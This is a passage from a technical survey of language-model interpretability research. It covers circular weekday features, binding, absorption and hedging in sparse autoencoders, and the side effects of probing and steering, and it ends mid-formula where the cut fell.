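A single concept can also need more than one direction without any joint code. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input on which it is active to a point in one or more dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that are either independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or components of a mixture that are never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

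Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of a mixture, with a separate direction for each breed. The days of the week, arranged in a circle, fit neither description. On a circle of radius 1, x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y. The coordinates are therefore not independent, however the axes are rotated. The days don't split into separate lines either, because any straight line passes through at most two of the seven points.

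Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature comes to being reducible. One score is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. When they ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents by the two scores combined, the weekday cluster came ninth.

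To test whether models use such circles, the researchers gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the token for the starting day, the researchers replaced that day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contained most of the information about the starting day that the model needed.

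In tests with points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also had a circle of weekdays but got only 8 of 49 questions right, about what guessing would give. A circle alone is therefore no evidence that a model can calculate with it. Months can form a circle in a toy model simply because of how they occur together.

No token is both Monday and Tuesday, so there is no interaction term to compute. The activation can still be a sum of features, one of which represents the day as a position in a plane. But steering can go wrong because, on a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points exactly at Tuesday. If the model uses only the angle, it will treat the sum as Tuesday.

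Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature is purely statistical, so only their interventions give evidence about whether the model uses these features.

### Which thing is under which?

A plain sum of "cat", "table" and "under" is the same whether the cat or the table is on top. Adding a vector for each role doesn't help:

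cat + lower + table + upper = table + lower + cat + upper

Connecting each thing to its role is called the binding problem. One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to multiply the vectors instead of adding them. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the concept vector by every number in the role vector. The two arrangements then differ by

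(cat − table) ⊗ (lower − upper)

which is also the interaction term between concept and role. A linear probe can still read the result. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, combining the stored table of products with the vector for "lower" returns the concept vector for whatever is underneath. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses this idea to construct probes for a sentence's subject, verb and object, and to explain why trained linear probes work.

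A transformer can often avoid the multiplication because it has a separate activation for each token. If the activation at "cat" contains cat + lower and the one at "table" contains table + upper, the pairings are unambiguous even though both activations are sums. Qin and colleagues found this kind of additive structure in experiments that exchanged family members' roles. A joint code becomes necessary when one activation has to hold both pairs, as the activation at the final full stop may.

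Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found additive structure in activations on texts with several relations per entity. For example, if a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, then "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear regression with two to five components recovered the person number and the relation number almost perfectly from the activations at the place names. In two dimensions, the activations formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. On a perfect grid, changing the relation shifts the activation by the same vector for every person, so the interaction term is zero.

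The researchers then moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid and had the model complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to". The score for "Berlin" was highest when its activation was in the cell for the second person and second relation. Large changes within the grid's subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while similar changes in a random subspace had little effect. But the regression finds only directions that predict the two numbers, so it could miss a joint code elsewhere in the activation.

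Models also bind things together in ways other than by position in a grid. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three mechanisms that models combine: one uses the order of the pairs in the text, one uses the word paired with the answer, and one points directly to the answer. For a question about which box held the medicine, most of the binding information reached the final token through the word "medicine" in the question. Blocking attention to that word in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent, and also blocking attention to the next token reduced it to 6 percent.

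## Do sparse autoencoders merge concepts that occur together?

Sparse autoencoders merge concepts that occur together in two main ways. In absorption, one feature implies another, and the latent for the narrower feature can take over representing the broader one. In hedging, the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and a latent for one feature can pick up parts of correlated features. Researchers produced both failures in toy data and then looked for them in language models, so their experiments are the most direct tests of whether toy-model results hold in language models.

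### How absorption saves active latents

Suppose a model represents "preposition" and "preposition of place" with directions vₚ and v_c, at right angles and of length 1. At "of" the activation contains only vₚ, and at "under" it contains vₚ + v_c. An autoencoder can reconstruct both words exactly in two ways:

| Word | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "of" | latent 1 (vₚ) | latent 1 (vₚ) |
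| "under" | latent 1 (vₚ) and latent 2 (v_c) | latent 2 (vₚ + v_c) |

In the earlier invented figures, 4 percent of tokens are prepositions of place and 8 percent are other prepositions. With one latent per feature, the two latents add 0.16 to the average number of active latents per token. With absorption they add only 0.12, a quarter less. Latent 1 still looks like a preposition latent, but it does not activate on any preposition of place.

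Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training favours this at every step. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder direction of latent 1 becomes vₚ − δv_c, and the decoder direction of latent 2 becomes v_c + δvₚ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average total size of the two latents is

0.04(2 − δ) + 0.08

which falls steadily until absorption is complete. The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If all directions must have length 1, latent 2 needs a strength of √2 at "under", and the saving in total size shrinks from 25 to about 15 percent. Absorption is still cheaper.

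The toy experiment used four orthogonal features and an autoencoder with four latents. Feature 0 was active on 25 percent of inputs and each of the others on 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but was off whenever feature 1 was on. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

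Milder versions of the relation gave milder absorption. The angles in this table follow from the strengths that the researchers reported:

| Relation between the features | Strength of latent 0 when both are on | Error in latent 1's direction |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1 implies 0, strengths fixed | 0 | 45° |
| 1 implies 0, strength of 0 varies | 0.22 | about 38° |
| 1 occurs with 0 in 95 percent of cases | 0.67 | about 18° |

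The last row matters for language, where most rules have exceptions. Absorption requires only a correlation close to one, not a strict implication. It also appeared in an autoencoder that limited how many latents could be active but didn't penalize their size, because each latent that absorption saves can represent something else.

### First letters in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept that other concepts imply. They chose the first letter of a token, since the token "short", for example, always starts with S. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, recorded the activation at each word, and used a logistic regression probe on these activations as the standard for comparison. None of the hundreds of public autoencoders they examined, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, had first-letter latents as accurate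 as the probe.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent did on other words.

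Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's spelling far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect after its component along the probe direction was removed. So the model used that S component to spell "short", even though the latent that seemed to stand for S was inactive.

The absorption rate measures how often this happens, as a share of the tokens whose first letter the probe gets right. A token counts as absorbed if all the main latents for the letter are off and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the main latent is only weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed part. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, adds measures that cover both cases. The original measure also works only up to layer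 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder the researchers tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. Published measurements show large failures in latents that look like clean detectors. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report a rate of 0.49 for a standard design with an L0 of 40 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives average scores of 36.3 and 33.1 out of 100 for autoencoders in layers 10 and 14, with spreads of about 20 points.

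Spelling is a special case because thousands of tokens each imply exactly one first letter, but there are also examples involving meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the autoencoder with 300 latents, one was active on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the one with 1,000, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

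Grammatical categories may be affected in the same way, since a latent for the word "under" could absorb most of the direction for "preposition". This could help explain why, in tests by Fereidouni and colleagues, switching off the latents most active on nouns did no more damage to nouns than to other parts of speech. If latents for particular nouns also contain the direction for "noun", the model would still have that information after the others were switched off.

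### Hedging when there are too few latents

In absorption, both features have a latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the case where one feature has no latent of its own. Their simplest autoencoder had a single latent for two features at right angles. Feature 1 was active on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 was active at the same time.

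| P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | feature 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 plus part of feature 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | the same mixture with a weak sparsity penalty, feature 1 with a strong one |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | feature 1 minus part of feature 2 |

Merging happens because it lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with feature 2 on 10 percent, and feature 2 never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 always misses feature 2, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards feature 2 makes it reconstruct both features imperfectly but lowers the average error to 0.07. If the two percentages are reversed, so that the pair is more common than feature 1 alone, the best angle is about 40 degrees.

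The activation here still contains both features, and a probe could separate them, unlike when correlated features collapse in the 2022 toy model.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only in the third row of the table. A latent that contains part of feature 2 is also active when feature 2 occurs alone, and a strong penalty discourages that extra activity. If feature 2 never occurs alone, there is no extra activity to penalize. When the features are negatively correlated, mixing them makes the latent less active, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing in that case either.

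With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features under ordinary correlation, even with the weak penalty that had allowed mixing before. When each feature has its own latent, the true directions reconstruct the input without error, so mixing features can't improve the reconstruction. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even with enough latents, too low an L0 also produces wrong directions. A real model also probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

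To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new latents, compared with a space spanned by random ones. They also continued training the original autoencoders to subtract the effect of extra training. Absorption shouldn't affect the result, because it leaves the decoder direction of the broader latent unchanged.

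They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The movement was greater than expected by chance at every width, and largest at 4,096 latents and below. In one case they added a single latent, which became active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links. This is the kind of pair that the toy experiments predict. The measure only records how latents move when new ones are added, so it can't show how far any latent was from a true feature.

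The two failures call for opposite changes to an autoencoder's size:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between features | implication, or nearly so | any correlation, positive or negative |
| Part of the training loss responsible | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | both | one |
| Effect of adding latents | worse | better |

### Tied autoencoders and activation peaks

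Absorption requires different encoder and decoder directions. The encoder direction for "preposition" has to point partly away from "preposition of place" so that the latent turns off on prepositions of place, while its decoder direction stays the same. A tied autoencoder uses one direction for both, so it can't do this. Tied autoencoders recovered implied features correctly in toy data with a latent for every feature, but those trained on Gemma-2-2B still had mixed latents.

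They went back to toy data to find out why. An ordinary autoencoder with eight latents for four independent features learned one feature twice and used another latent for a combination of two features. The tied autoencoder learned the four features and left the other latents unused, even when some features implied others.

The tied autoencoder also failed when it had five latents for 20 features and some features occurred together. When the features were independent, it recovered the five with the highest product of frequency and squared strength. The researchers then made feature 12 active whenever feature 5 or 7 was. Feature 12 had no latent of its own, and the latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of it, along with a negative part of each other. This is hedging, which explains how tying can fix one failure but not the other. The wrong directions were at right angles to each other,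 so a penalty on overlap would again have had no effect.

A histogram of a clean latent's activation strengths had one peak, while a mixed latent's had four. The mixed latent for feature 7 activated strongly when feature 7 was on and weakly when feature 12 was on without feature 7, which produced two peaks. The latent's negative component of feature 5 split each of them in two.

The researchers used this pattern to correct the latents. During training, they penalized each latent for overlapping with activations on which it was only weakly active. This restored the right directions in the toy data and also worked with slight superposition. In one test, though, the corrected autoencoder had no latent for the feature that mattered most to reconstruction.

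The method has not worked well on language models so far, possibly because the peaks there are not clearly separate. Extra peaks are also ambiguous evidence. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, so a correct latent for Monday would also be weakly active on Tuesday. A feature whose strength varies continuously might have no distinct peak.

### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

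The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest containing the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Each group had to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the training loss added up the five reconstruction errors.

Suppose the latent for "preposition" is in the first group and the one for "preposition of place" is in the last. If the first latent were off at "under", the small autoencoder would miss the preposition there, and the larger groups couldn't reduce that part of the loss. Training therefore favors keeping broad latents active.

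At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard design. It also needed one latent per first letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

The larger drawback is hedging, since the inner groups are narrow autoencoders. Hedging adds a positive component of the narrower feature to the broad latent's encoder direction, while absorption adds a negative one, so Chanin and colleagues gave the groups different weights in the loss so that the two errors could cancel. In a toy model with one broad feature and three equally common narrower ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. When the narrower features occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the inputs with the broad feature, no single weight worked for all three. The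 best compromise left some absorption of the rarest feature and some hedging of the most common.

In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores. Some of this evidence now looks weak. Chanin (2026) audited the same set of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two tests of how well latents separate concepts could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. For several settings of these tests, a different Matryoshka variant scored best in each of three training runs. Bussmann and colleagues had relied on both tests to argue that Matryoshka latents are better separated. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so it doesn't affect the drop from 0.49 to 0.05.

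Matryoshka autoencoders also detected features best on artificial data. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and includes both implication and correlation between features. Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents achieved an F1 score of up to about 0.88 on this dataset. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had worse latents. Their reconstructions improved as the features overlapped more, but their latents matched the true features less well.

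Other designs reduce absorption too. A transcoder predicts a layer's MLP output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In the two layers mentioned earlier, the transcoders from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* scored 28.6 and 25.0, about eight points lower than the autoencoders, but the spreads were larger than this difference. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency between examples. It reports less absorption than with Matryoshka autoencoders and no loss of reconstruction quality, including on an eight-billion-parameter model.

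*C²R* also reports less overlap between latents and treats this as an improvement. Less overlap is a doubtful standard for correlated concepts, because the tied autoencoder's wrong latents had no overlap at all, and the true directions of related words did overlap in the networks trained on Wikipedia. A Matryoshka design also doesn't establish which latents are correct. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that training isn't guaranteed to produce the same useful latents in every run or at every L0.

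### Why an optimal autoencoder can't keep an implication

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks what properties a solution must have if no small change can improve it. The analysis assumes an ideal encoder, so it concerns the objective itself, which calls for low reconstruction error, small total strength, no negative strengths, and directions of length 1.

For two latents that are sometimes off, one resulting condition is easy to check. Let θ be the angle between their directions and m₂ the average strength of latent 2. Then −cos θ must lie within the range of values that

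z₂/m₂ − 1

takes on tokens where latent 1 is off.

Suppose latent 1 stands for "preposition" and latent 2 for "preposition of place", and latent 2 has a strength z₂ of 1 on 4 percent of tokens. If the two were independent, z₂ would sometimes be 0 and sometimes 1 while latent 1 was off, so the range would run from −1 to 24 and allow any angle. But if every preposition of place is a preposition, z₂ is always 0 when latent 1 is off. The only possible value is then −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal autoencoder therefore can't have a separate latent for each feature.

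The autoencoder can avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive, either by giving every kind of preposition its own latent or by letting the narrower latent absorb part of the broader one. Even strongly correlated features satisfy the condition, provided that each sometimes reaches its full range while the other is off. Implication is therefore a more basic obstacle than correlation for this kind of autoencoder.

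The theory also covers some hedging. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog" and only "dog" has a latent, the optimal latent for "dog" must include part of the direction for "labrador". The other latents can exclude a feature that varies enough on its own, and a stronger sparsity penalty makes this easier, as it did in the toy experiment.

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active across much of the French text, including every token where one grammatical latent was active.

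This result limits what co-occurrence counts can reveal. In a well-trained autoencoder, no latent should strictly imply another, however often the model's own features do. The absence of strict implication is necessary but not sufficient for keeping features separate. Neither of the toy features that occurred together in 95 percent of cases strictly implied the other, yet the trained autoencoder partly merged them.

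The objective also, in effect, treats each concept as a ray that starts from a central point. A quantity that is active more than half the time gets two latents with opposite directions, which explains the opposed pairs that Sun and colleagues found. If there are enough latents, the best solution gives each distinct ray in the data its own latent, because using one latent that points straight at an activation is penalized less than using two. Widening an autoencoder therefore doesn't make it converge on the model's features.

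Merging can also remove the narrower concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) considers one latent for a family, such as fruit, in place of separate latents for apple, banana and pear. If k members are active at once and the part that distinguishes each has size α, the shared latent is cheaper once the sparsity penalty exceeds

α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is the lost detail, α²k, divided by the number of latents saved. It is 0.5 for two active members and an α of 0.5. The paper also calls this case absorption, although here the broad direction replaces the narrow ones.

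### The autoencoder's objective or the model's code

The evidence suggests that absorption comes mainly from the autoencoder's training objective. The autoencoder merged the toy features even though they were linear and at right angles, and it had enough latents to represent them separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe detected the letter S at the token "short", and the intervention showed that the model used this information there. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept at that token.

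The results in *SynthSAEBench* support the same view. Logistic regression probes detected the artificial features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoder, although the probes had the advantage of labels. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis, but the results don't establish this for language models. The autoencoders fail even though every feature in the dataset is linear, but the dataset contains no circles or joint codes, which could cause further errors in a real model.

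Hedging is harder to confirm in real autoencoders. The same pressure surely exists there, because they have too few latents and language is full of correlations. But if a model stores "December" and "Christmas" in overlapping directions, a correct latent for one will point partly towards the other. Without knowing the true directions, a researcher can't tell how much of the overlap came from the autoencoder.

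The objective can also hide a real property of the model. Dorrell argues that an autoencoder would split broad latents whether or not the network had hierarchies, so the splitting is not evidence against them. By the same reasoning, it does not support them either. If the model had two mutually exclusive features, one for prepositions of place and one for all other prepositions, the autoencoder's latents would look much the same. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could train a probe on prepositions that have nothing to do with place, test whether it also identifies "under" as a preposition, and then remove the probe's direction at that word to see whether the model's predictions change.

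## Can probes and steering separate correlated concepts in real models?

Linear probes can usually separate correlated concepts in a real language model if their training data contain enough examples of one concept without the other. But steering a model towards one concept often changes several others, even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the data used to find the direction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using text in which they controlled the correlation between concepts.

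### Generated sentences with four known concepts

A grammar with random choices produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), for a total of 11 label values.

The researchers correlated two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating training sentences that had both. They set the correlation at several levels from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a method that had confused the two values would do worse on them.

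The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained probes and sparse autoencoders on their activations. Most of the autoencoders used a middle layer. The ReLU design limits latents with a penalty on their size, the TopK design keeps 128 latents active, and SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how features are arranged. A fourth design, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), reconstructs the difference between the last-layer activations of two sentences. Under certain conditions, this provably recovers the concepts that differ between the sentences, even if they are correlated.

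### How well the methods find each concept

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, the researchers chose the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label on the training data, measured the same correlation on the test sentences, and averaged the results across values. A score of 1 would mean every value has a latent that tracks it perfectly. For probes, they used the probe's output in place of a latent's activation.

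Probes beat the autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9, generally by a wide margin. Probes have the advantage of labels, so this mainly supports using them when the target concept is already known. The scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell, while the SSAE's score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, probes again did best, but their scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

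A steady score doesn't prove that a method has separated the concepts. Suppose a latent is active only on positive science sentences, and all values are equally common in the test data. Its correlation would still be about 0.5 with "science" and 0.4 with "positive".

Four further measures help to identify what the autoencoders get wrong. Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept. For latent i it is

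Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the share of the latent's importance that belongs to concept j. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a latent that is useful for only one concept scores 1, a latent split evenly between two scores 0.5, and a latent equally useful for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept instead of each latent, so it is high if a single latent is enough to predict the concept. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the latents together, and explicitness measures whether a simple classifier is enough.

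The autoencoders scored high on everything except completeness. Most latents responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. When the researchers limited how many latents a probe could use, scores levelled off at about ten latents for most autoencoder designs and at more for the ReLU design. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with a single latent might fail to change the target concept but would rarely change anything else.

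### Steering one latent at a time

For each concept value, the researchers took the latent that correlated best with it and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent changed. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much each concept's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), changed. The probes were trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and were accurate on their own concepts but no better than chance on the others.

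If Sᵢⱼ is the effect of steering latent i on concept value j, the two scores are

selectivity of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

The sums leave out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. Selectivity is high if a latent changes little besides its target, and independence is high if other latents have little effect on that target. Both scores can exceed 1.

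With 11 values, each sum has seven to nine terms, so a latent that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a score of 0.3, the effect on the target is two to three times the average side effect, but the side effects together are more than three times the effect on the target. The table gives the average scores at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Model and autoencoder | Independence at 0.1 | Independence at 0.9 | Selectivity at 0.1 | Selectivity at 0.9 |
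|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-70M, SSAE | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SSAE | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered six of the 12 scores and raised the other six, and the average rose from 0.42 to 0.46. Correlation in the data used to fit the autoencoder therefore can't explain most of the spill-over, which was already large at a correlation of 0.1.

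Some latents did much better than these averages. The most selective TopK latent in Pythia-70M scored 1.01 at a correlation of 0.1, so its effect on its target was as large as all its side effects combined. The ReLU results are weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in general, because roughly 40 to 50 percent of the ReLU latents were active at once.

The spill-over might also come from steering with the wrong latents, since a latent that detects a concept in the input doesn't necessarily control it in the output. The researchers therefore repeated the test with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes. Steering became stronger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

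Complete correlation did visibly affect the models' writing. When prompted with "Once upon a time," and steered with a science latent from uncorrelated data, Gemma-2-2B wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With a latent from data in which science always occurred with positive sentiment, it wrote about "a brave little girl" with a heart condition. One pair of examples is weak evidence, but it fits the researchers' observation that such latents tend to change several concepts.

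### Steering two latents together

Spill-over could also arise if one latent's effect depends on another latent. To test this, the researchers steered two latents separately, added the two changes in log-odds, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sums explained nearly all the variance in the actual effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00) at both correlations. Each latent thus affects several concepts, but its effects are much the same whether or not the other latent is on.

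This result is nearly guaranteed for the SSAE. Its latents change the last layer, where the probes are also applied, and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is the sum of its responses to each. The ReLU and TopK results are more informative because there are several nonlinear layers between the steered layer and the probed layer.

Two steering vectors can work badly together even when their effects add. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between its vectors for a concise and an expert tone. If both vectors have length 1, their sum moves the activation only 0.55 units along each direction. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones have a cosine of 0.46, so their sum moves it 1.46 units along each. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared several ways of applying two vectors at once. All of them reduced expression of the intended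 traits by at least 15 percent, and in many cases one trait dominated.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found damage that appeared only when they suppressed several latents together. Their grid compares interventions on a single latent, a set of latents and a random direction at a range of strengths. In Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, they took three latents associated with the philosophical language the model uses when asked what fascinates it. The latents' directions were close to right angles to each other, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

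The researchers subtracted 500 units of a latent's direction while the model wrote a soup recipe, explained a car engine or described how to change a tyre. The average activation was about 1,577 units long. Suppressing one latent left the texts intact, but suppressing all three produced recipes with the usual headings and meaningless codes in place of content.

Changing three directions by 500 units each moves the activation about as far as changing one direction by 1,000, so the combined change should be compared with a larger change along one direction. The table shows how many texts contained the meaningless codes, across both the practical tasks and open questions such as what fascinates the model.

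| Change to the activations | Texts with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| the three latents, 500 units each | 7 of 72 |
| one of the three latents, 1,000 units | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, 1,000 units each | 6 of 2,400 |
| five other sets of three latents, 500 units each | 0 of 360 |

In Gemma-2-2B-it, strengthening three latents together made 58 percent of the practical texts break down, while random changes of the same size did so in 1.7 percent. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the codes. Other sets of latents made between 8 and 54 percent of their texts break down in other ways, such as endless repetition. The evidence that three latents do more than one at equal size is weaker, because it depends on seven texts against one and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

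These results don't necessarily contradict Mueller and colleagues, who measured log-odds instead of finished text. Suppose a failure has log-odds of −4, and suppressing either of two latents adds 2. The probability of failure rises from about 2 percent to 12 percent with one latent suppressed, and to 50 percent with both. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but someone reading the texts would see failures increase by much more than the sum of the two separate increases.

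### Overlap inside the model

Mueller and colleagues varied the data for the probes and autoencoders, but not the data used to train the language models. Concepts are correlated in ordinary text too. If scientific writing often uses the passive voice, for example, a model may have learned overlapping directions for the two concepts, and using balanced sentences for the probes and autoencoders would not remove the overlap. The experiment therefore can't rule out correlations in the language models' training data as a cause of the spill-over. It also covers only four simple concepts in a narrow range of sentences.

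*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compared six models that differed in how far training had separated two domains of knowledge. It used three standard methods to make each model forget one domain. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter of the damage to the other domain under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less damage under the third. The data and the forgetting methods were the same for all six models, so this is good evidence that overlap inside a model causes side effects. It doesn't establish that correlated text causes the overlap. The result also may not apply to steering, because forgetting changes a model's weights and steering does not.

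*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that superposition makes even logically independent concepts overlap. To change only one concept, a steering vector must be at right angles to the directions that detect all the others. If those directions span the whole space, no such vector exists. Some spill-over is then unavoidable, but it could be tiny for most pairs of concepts.

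The largest measurement of spill-over suggests that steering one behaviour commonly changes others, and that the changes are often substantial. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used difference-of-means directions to steer three models on about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

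One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in the side effects of steering. In the models' ordinary answers, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 percent, so the side effects don't simply reproduce how the behaviours normally occur together. But the steering vectors came from prompts that encouraged or suppressed each behaviour, and prompts that encourage a behaviour may also encourage elaboration. A difference of means would then include elaboration along with the target behaviour. Answer length explained at most 19 percent of the measured effects, which limits this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

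The angle between two steering vectors poorly predicted their side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23 percent. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. A measure that gives the same value in both directions, such as cosine similarity, cannot predict these opposite effects.

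### Predicting which steering vectors will work

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* looks for warning signs in the activations themselves. It covers six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Each steering vector μ is a difference of means, and its steerability is the rate at which the model's preference for the intended answer grows with the steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

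SNR = ‖μ‖² / [tr(Σ⁺) + tr(Σ⁻)]

The ratio divides the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups by the variance within each group, summed over all dimensions. Across datasets and layers, the ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. It was still 0.74 for all models together after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

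To find out why the ratio works, the researchers built artificial activations with known feature directions:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

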